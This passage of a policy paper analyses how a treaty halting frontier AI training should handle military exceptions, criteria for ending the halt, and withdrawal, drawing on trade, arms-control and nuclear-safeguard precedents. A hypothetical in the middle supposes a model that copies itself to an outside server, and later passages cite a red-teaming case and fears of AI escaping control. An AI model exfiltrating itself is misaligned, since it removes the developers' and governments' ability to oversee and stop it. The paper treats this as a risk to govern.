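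In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel interpreted Article XXI for the first time. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory and argued that the panel could not review a security measure. The panel disagreed, holding that a state may judge what is necessary, but that whether there is a war or an emergency is a question of fact. The state must also describe its security interests in good faith, and the measure must be plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia passed this test easily because of its conflict with Ukraine.

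In December 2022, four WTO panels found that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations, so the security exception did not cover the tariffs that the United States had placed on steel and aluminium in 2018. The United States replied that it had held for more than seventy years that WTO panels cannot review questions of national security. It kept the tariffs and filed appeals that the WTO's appeals body had too few members to hear.

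| Case | Who judged necessity under the clause | Result | From complaint to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nicaragua v. United States* | The court | Exception rejected | 2 years 2 months |
| *Djibouti v. France* | The state, in good faith | Refusal allowed, but France owed reasons | 2 years 5 months |
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* | The state, if a real emergency existed | Exception accepted | 2 years 7 months |
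| US steel and aluminium (China's case) | The state, if a real emergency existed | Exception rejected | 4 years 8 months |

A and B should not copy Article XXI. The requirement of an emergency restrained the United States in the steel case, but in January 2030 that requirement would plainly be met, since an emergency sets off the halt. The phrase "essential security interests" is no stricter. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) writes that China views the security risks of AI partly in terms of the safety of its regime and ruling party. If B shared that view, it could claim that almost any useful model protected an essential interest.

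Review by a tribunal would also come too late. The fastest of these rulings took more than two years, and the training run in A's laboratory has five weeks left. If A and B want any exception to the duty to stop, the training has to stay paused while somebody examines the claim.

### The submarine clause

Nuclear safeguards contain the best-known military carve-out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from building them, but it does not bar them from powering submarines with reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it for a permitted military purpose.

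The state must first tell the agency what it is doing and confirm that it will not use the material in a weapon. The two then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long the material will be exempt from inspection. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of this material, and inspections resume when it returns to peaceful use. The agency may not demand classified knowledge of the military activity, and agreeing to the arrangement does not mean that it approves of the activity.

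No state had used the paragraph in nearly fifty years when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Australia is to get submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, each holding enough for several bombs. Australia began negotiating the necessary arrangement with the agency in 2023. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and its partners are to deliver the reactors as sealed units, which would make it very hard to remove anything unnoticed.

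China objected, partly over who should approve the arrangement. Paragraph 14 requires the agency's agreement but doesn't specify whether that means its director general, its board or all its members, an ambiguity that caused no problems while nobody used the clause.

A and B can borrow the duties to give notice and report quantities from nuclear safeguards, but the other rules suit AI poorly. Uranium in a sealed reactor stays there until it is removed, and inspectors can then weigh it. But a military laboratory can copy a model's weights to a civilian laboratory in an afternoon while keeping the original.

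### Military exclusions in AI law

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who sells or uses them. The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption. According to the Act's recitals, a system with both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, and so does a military system that someone later uses for policing, even temporarily.

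The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defence entirely, in line with the organisation's founding statute. A state is also "not required" to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, so each government can decide how far it covers its intelligence services. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

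Neither text stops anyone from training a model, so an exclusion has relatively minor consequences. The EU's rule also takes effect too late for a halt. If A trained a model exclusively for its army and released it to companies a year later, a halt that followed the Act's approach would cover the model only from its release, after the training it was supposed to prevent.

### What the White House Accord covers

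On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the operative passages. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to monitor them for dangers "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and a board committee oversees the arrangement. The passages do not mention armed forces, weapons or intelligence agencies.

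In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) complains that the accord fails to regulate autonomous weapons. That is right about the use of weapons, but the accord's promises about training depend on who trains a model, not on what it is for. The quoted wording would seem to cover a frontier model that Google trained for the Pentagon, but it would not cover one that the Pentagon trained itself.

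The accord's omission of the government's own laboratories makes little practical difference for now, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the signatories also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A law with the same scope would exclude those laboratories without mentioning them.

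A halt could acquire the same gap by accident. Keep the Future Human gives an example of a pause in which the US government asks companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. A treaty with similar wording would leave out the military even without an explicit carve-out, because it would apply only to companies. A and B should therefore write that the duty to stop applies "whoever carries out the training, including the armed forces and intelligence services".

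### How a run changes its label

In most treaties, a military carve-out weakens the limit roughly in proportion to the military's share of the activity. If warships burn 2% of a country's fuel, exempting them from a fuel limit leaves 98% of the limit's effect. Even a small carve-out from a training halt can defeat its purpose, because a single exempt run can produce the kind of model the halt is meant to prevent, and a military data centre can lose control of that model as easily as a civilian one.

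Suppose countries A and B agree to stop all covered training "except for military purposes". On 8 January 2030, the agreement requires A's laboratory to freeze a training run whose model has copied itself to an outside server. That morning, A's defence ministry orders the finished model for intelligence analysis. The laboratory changes the customer's name on the paperwork but not the chips, data or code, and the run ends on 11 February as planned. After the halt, the ministry lets the laboratory sell the model to banks and hospitals.

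B cannot prove that the exception was abused, because it may not have been. The ministry does want the model, since general-purpose training teaches a model to write software, read documents and plan, and an army needs all of that. The specifically military part might be a short final stage that uses 1% of the operations, so a real need for that 1% would justify exempting the other 99%. B's ministry then places a similar order, and by mid-January both powers are training at full speed without having broken the treaty.

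The same thing could happen on a larger scale with buildings. The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes plans for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 memo Trump told the FBI and the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. These policies are ordinary for a government that takes AI seriously, but they mean that A's laboratories will probably have military contracts and secure buildings by 2030. A halt with a carve-out would give A a reason to move its best runs into those buildings.

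### Five ways to write the clause

| Approach | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| No exception | "The duty to stop applies to all covered training, whatever its purpose. No party may invoke its security to excuse a breach." |
| Notice and a time limit | "A party may continue a named run for up to 30 days after giving the agency its reasons in writing." |
| A compute ceiling | "Each party may use up to 10^22 FLOP a month for military training." |
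| Inspection by alternative means | "A party may shield a military site from full access if it shows by other means that no covered training takes place there." |
| Loss of reciprocal duties | "While one party relies on an exception, the other may carry out the same amount of training." |

Without a military exception, armies could still use the models they have and adapt them within the limits in Annex A, which by January 2030 would allow 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP for each model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token, or piece of a word, that the model reads. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, the allowance covers about 2.7 billion tokens, or some two billion words of manuals, intercepts and field reports. Armies would have to do without stronger general models, which the treaty exists to stop.

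Even a 30-day exception could allow enough computation to train a dangerous model. In that time, 100,000 H100-class chips at half speed perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the 5 × 10^25 that a dangerous model takes with B's methods in the earlier breakout example. A time limit works when the harm grows slowly, as with a tariff. It would not work for the halt on training, but it would suit some of the treaty's lesser duties. For example, A might delay an inspector's visit to a military site for three days during an exercise, provided that it explained why and kept the site's chips switched off.

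The compute ceiling in the table is also too generous. Over a six-month halt it adds up to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency has tripled every year since signature, that much compute in January 2027 would do the work of about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at signature, sixteen times the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft. The ceiling would also favour A, which has better methods. A ceiling low enough to be safe would allow little that Annex A does not already allow. It may still be useful as a limit on secrecy, if militaries had to report the size of runs below it but could keep the data and methods from the agency.

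The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for inspecting sensitive sites without full access. During a challenge inspection, a state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion of a violation in another way. At a military data centre, inspectors could measure the power supply from outside, count the chips in a few randomly chosen halls and check the cabling, without seeing any code. If that did not satisfy the agency, the chips would stay off, as they would at any other site.

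In the convention's first 25 years no state asked for a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure works between rivals. In 1998 the US Congress also passed a law that lets the president refuse any inspection under the convention that might threaten national security, an exception the convention itself does not contain. A state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, but a refusal would still keep the inspectors out. A and B should each have to show, before the AI treaty takes effect, that their domestic laws contain no such power.

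Releasing other states from their reciprocal duties to a state that invokes an exception addresses a gap in general treaty law. If state A seriously breaks a treaty, state B may suspend its own duties. But if A lawfully invokes an exception, it has not broken the treaty, so B stays bound unless the text provides otherwise. China faced a version of this problem when it answered the American steel tariffs with its own. In 2023 a WTO panel ruled that China's tariffs broke the rules, although other panels had already ruled against the American ones.

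If one state invokes a security exception to resume training, letting the other do the same would discourage false claims of emergency. Suppose a month in which states A and B both stop training is worth 3 to A, a month in which only A trains is worth 5, and a month in which both train is worth 1. If B must keep to the halt, A gains 2 by inventing an emergency. If B may match A's training, A loses 2. In a real emergency, where a new model was worth another 4 to A, A would still invoke the exception, since 1 + 4 is more than 3. But matching doubles the amount of risky training, which adds to the danger that prompted the halt. The right to match therefore makes more sense as a penalty for using a very small exception than as a reason to allow a large one.

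### Whether a military power would sign

The main objection to a treaty without an exception is that no military power would accept it, and there is good evidence for this. Lonergan lists the advantages both the United States and China see in military AI, including in intelligence analysis, targeting, and command and control, and quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". European governments insisted on military exclusions even in laws that do not stop any training. Mahmood adds that past arms treaties either set equal limits for equal powers or came after the weaker side had concluded it could not win. A and B are not equals, and each may want a way out that the other cannot block.

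Military powers have often signed arms agreements without a security exception. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, states promise "never under any circumstances" to develop or use chemical weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. The Biological Weapons Convention and the 1963 test ban have no security exception either. A separate clause in each treaty lets a state withdraw if its supreme interests are in danger. Governments seem to prefer a public exit to an exception that rivals could use quietly.

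The comparison has limits. Most armies had decided that germ weapons were of little use to them, and few would now say that about AI. The Soviet Union also cheated on the biological convention. But because the convention had no military carve-out, the Soviet programme was illegal, and other governments could have acted on the violation if they had been able to prove it.

The opposing claim is that A and B should settle the matter now because an exception written during a crisis would be wider. In January 2027 neither defence ministry has a training run to protect. By January 2030 A's may have one that is five weeks from completion, and its lawyers would draft the exception to cover it. American trade agreements show how such exceptions can widen after a government runs into the limits of an older one. The 1956 treaty with Nicaragua let judges decide what was necessary. The 2006 agreement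 with Peru lets a party take measures that "it considers necessary" and adds that if a party invokes the exception, a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada also leaves the judgment to the state, and it drops the GATT's list of situations in which the exception can be used.

Fear could instead make governments more willing to give up military exceptions. If both governments believed in January 2030 that the next model might escape their control, they might agree within days to stop military runs too. A drafter should not count on this, because armed forces plan for the possibility that the other side is bluffing, and some of B's officers would suspect a trick if the alarm started in A's laboratory.

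On balance, the case for settling the exception early is stronger, mainly because the ministries can get much of what they need without permission to train. Inspection by alternative means can largely protect their secrets, and they would keep their working models. In a war or an attack by a third country, A and B could end the halt together or leave the treaty. The duty to stop can therefore apply without exception. The duties to disclose information and admit inspectors can have narrow exceptions, with notice, deadlines and the chips switched off in the meantime.

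If one side still refuses to sign, the fallback should be to exempt one named run at a time. The agency would have to confirm each run's size before it resumed, and the other side could claim a matching exemption. Exempted runs over the whole halt would stay within a total number of operations that A and B had fixed in 2027.

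## Setting how the halt ends and how a party may leave

A defence ministry that gives up its exception will ask how long it must go without new models. Under the trigger described earlier, A and B stop training on 8 January 2030, and if the panel confirms the danger, a six-month halt follows, lasting until early August. Negotiators will most want to postpone deciding what happens then. The right time to resume depends on safety research that the halt is largely meant to give researchers time to do, and in January 2027 nobody can describe the test a safe model would have to pass.

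Few people have worked on how a halt should end. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that early proposals concentrated on the restrictions and included little about how they would end, although some people see the lack of consensus on this as an obstacle to any treaty.

### Relaxation, termination and withdrawal

Finke assumes an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. Meeting a *relaxation condition* raises the cap, and meeting a *termination condition* ends the agreement for good. *Withdrawal* means one state leaves while the treaty stays in force for the others.

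A treaty with only two parties ends when either one withdraws. A standby agreement also has to separate the end of a halt from the end of the treaty. When A and B resume training, the inspectors should stay and the trigger should remain active. Otherwise, they would have no agreement in place when the next danger arose.

### What could show that a halt has done its work

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015. None includes criteria for when it should end. They set how long the treaty lasts, or they regulate how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. The ban on biological weapons had little need for criteria for ending because nobody who signed it expected to want the weapons back, but most people who propose an AI halt want it to end.

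Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies work to satisfy it on paper. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, and *precedent* means that the condition has a good record in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

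| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so ending needs everyone's consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
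| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Criteria that a body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to check, but the date is unrelated to the danger. Laboratories that expect no renewal can also spend the last years preparing to resume work. Japan prepared in this way to build larger battleships. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington treaty for all five powers. Its designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a ship nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons, and construction began in November 1937. An AI halt could allow a much larger build-up. If one party's stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, its laboratories would have 32 times as much computing power when the halt expired as when it began.

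Preparedness is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, and it covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments may be more or less cautious than the council, or may care more about unemployment than about rogue AI. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, or can explain its output from a complete list of understandable features inside the model.

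Testing a system by attacking it is more practical, but a good result can be misleading, as Finke's example shows. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past one system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Under a treaty that relied on the first round, the parties would have relaxed the halt too soon.

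Incidents are easier to count. One database recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But a state that wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents, and a year with few incidents involving old models is weak evidence about stronger ones. The "medium" rating for accuracy therefore seems too high. A joint AI project would remove the race between companies, but it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation. If ending the halt required B to join the project, B could prolong the halt by staying out.

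The last option in the table is to impose the restrictions now and have a new organisation work out when to lift them. Finke adapts this from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which states promised to study the ozone layer and left binding limits to a later protocol. An AI agreement would put the limits first, because AI develops too fast for states to study it beforehand.

### Five years, or as long as it takes

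Finke recommends a five-year agreement under which the new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree on conditions within five years, they could either agree to extend the restrictions for two more years or let them end.

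Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has no end date. They argue that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but that nobody knows how hard it is to make superhuman AI safe, so states should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if they can. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: a research field with a years-long record of solving safety problems, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These conditions appear in the paper's discussion. The draft articles instead leave the decision to the Executive Council, which can revise the agreement by consensus, and to a review conference every three years.

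Critics who would rather keep developing AI slowly under government control object that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. They add that its limits on research would also slow safety work, because researchers learn much from experiments on capable models. Defenders reply that the Council could approve new training once developers made a credible case for its safety, and that the standard for such a case should be left to people who will know more by then.

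The defenders are probably right that nobody can write the final standard in advance, but a plan that needs decades has to survive that long. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which contains Plan A, superintelligence is delayed from 2030 to 2040, and one commenter reads the scenario as implying that the treaty will eventually collapse. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 77% chance of lasting five years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Even rough criteria would therefore be worth having if A and B could use them early.

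### Who gains by refusing to agree

If the parties never agree on criteria, the halt lapses under Finke's proposal but continues under MIRI's. This is the biggest difference between the two proposals and, as with other defaults, it determines which side can get what it wants by waiting.

In A and B's treaty, Finke's five years would run out in January 2035. In this example, A then wants to resume and B does not, and agreed criteria would be worth 6 to each.

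| If A and B agree on no criteria | Worth to A | Worth to B | Who gains by stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt lapses | 8 | 2 | A |
| The halt continues | 2 | 8 | B |
| Rough criteria from an annex apply | 5 | 5 | Neither |

If the halt lapses unless the parties agree on criteria, A can reject every proposal as unscientific and get 8. B would have to weaken the criteria until they were also worth 8 to A. If the halt continues until they agree, B can ask for one more study every year, and A has to accept criteria that are nearly impossible to meet. Both could stall without lying, because honest experts will disagree about whether a model is safe.

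The roles could also be reversed. A might be content with a halt that preserved its seven-month lead, while B wanted to use a better method its researchers had found. In January 2027 neither state knows which side it will be on, so both have reason to accept a default that favours neither.

The treaty needs criteria for ending the halt in an annex at signature, even if they are crude. The annex might require that the laboratory can explain what went wrong, that its remedy has withstood 90 days of public attempts to break it, and that inspectors have found no hidden training. The agency could replace these tests as research improved. The panel would report every six months on whether the laboratories had met them. If they had, the limits would rise by one step unless both states voted against it; otherwise, the halt would continue unless both voted to end it.

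Raising the limits in steps also avoids releasing five years of new chips at once. Under the earlier Annex A, the limit for new models is 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in January 2030. If the automatic cuts stopped during the halt, three tenfold increases would raise it to 1.6 × 10^25, still below the 5 × 10^25 that a dangerous model takes in the breakout example. A tripling of efficiency would reduce the compute for a dangerous model to 1.7 × 10^25, so the panel would have to check progress in methods before each step.

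### Leaving because of "supreme interests"

Most arms treaties use a withdrawal formula from the 1963 test ban, which lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must give advance notice, and many treaties also require it to describe the events. Because each state judges for itself whether the condition is met, the other parties' real protection is the notice period. In a halt treaty the formula would not restrain anyone, because the event that set off the halt would be extraordinary enough to justify leaving.

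The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had only that one day left to wait. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no rule for suspending one. A and B should specify that a state that suspends its notice must restart the full waiting period if it later decides to leave.

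The United States left the ABM Treaty in an orderly way. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented defences against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. Russia called this a mistake but did not dispute the American right to leave. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Russia responded the next day by declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on missile cuts that had never taken effect. On 15 June, builders broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska.

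Russia kept inspectors out without leaving New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Inspections under the treaty stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never restarted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The United States also kept to them while taking some countermeasures, Breaking Defense (2026) reports.

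The limits therefore lasted almost six years without inspections. Satellites can watch missile silos, and deploying more warheads takes time. But in the breakout example, a state with 10,000 hidden chips needs 5.8 months, so almost six years without inspectors would allow about twelve attempts. A halt treaty should treat any suspension as notice of withdrawal, with the chips switched off until the notice period ends.

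New START also shows how a treaty with a fixed term can end by default. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, and Donald Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently never answered, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", DW (2026) reported. Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, but Liang (2026) notes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that neither country is under any legally binding limit. Neither government had to decide to end the treaty, and a halt due to expire in 2035 could end the same way if one party left an offer to extend it unanswered.

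### When circumstances change

A state may also try to leave on grounds the treaty does not mention. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets it invoke a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining duties. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

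The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* explains that this doctrine applies only in exceptional circumstances. Hungary invoked it when trying to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing political change, the project's falling economic value and new environmental knowledge. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen and the treaty had clauses for adapting to them. Similarly, A could hardly claim in 2030 that rapid progress in AI was unforeseen.

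Finke thinks the doctrine might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A and B can prevent a dispute over this by naming the event in the treaty, so that it counts as foreseen, and by providing a remedy for it. Otherwise, if one party objected to the other's claim that the doctrine applied, they would have twelve months to settle the matter before either could ask for conciliation, and the conciliators would then have another twelve months to write a non-binding report.

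### How much notice to require

Exit clauses can help attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes them as insurance for a state in case others leave or conditions change, while long notice periods discourage sudden, opportunistic exits. The length of the notice period has to balance providing that insurance against discouraging such exits.

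Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which an outside country that has been well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free to train by the time it is ready. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four. Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit*, and four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in those agreements, so most require longer. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

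This calculation gives the longest notice period that is safe for a member facing an outside rival. It does not show how much warning B needs if A just wants to race. If A gave notice on 8 January 2030 to save the run with five weeks of training left, a four-month notice period would keep the run frozen until 8 May. MIRI's twelve months would keep it frozen until January 2031, and A's government might reconsider in that time. The Paris Agreement's long wait had a similar effect. Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after he lost an election. His successor rejoined within four months.

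A twelve-month notice period carries little risk early in a halt, since Scher and colleagues expect the next country after the United States and China to need perhaps two years to catch up. If an outsider can build a data centre in four months, A would lose eight months by waiting twelve. That loss becomes dangerous about sixteen months into the halt, when the outsider is within eight months of the frozen frontier. A and B could therefore normally require twelve months' notice, but only four if the agency confirms that an outsider has started building a data centre able to exceed the limits. They should also agree that if a party gives notice shortly before a halt, the full notice period runs from the day the halt begins. Similarly, under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends.

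MIRI's draft goes much further and would require a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them permanently. Other members could still attack the state's AI projects after it left. A, which owns the most chips, would probably not sign such a clause, and B could not enforce it. Finke warns that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the agreement.

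A milder condition would keep the chips off and the inspectors in place until the notice period ended, then require the departing state to keep declaring its chips and large training runs for another year. A and B would have to write that last duty into the treaty, because the Vienna Convention releases parties from further duties when a treaty ends unless the text provides otherwise. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, has obligations that last much longer after a state leaves. Investments made before the departure stay protected for twenty years.
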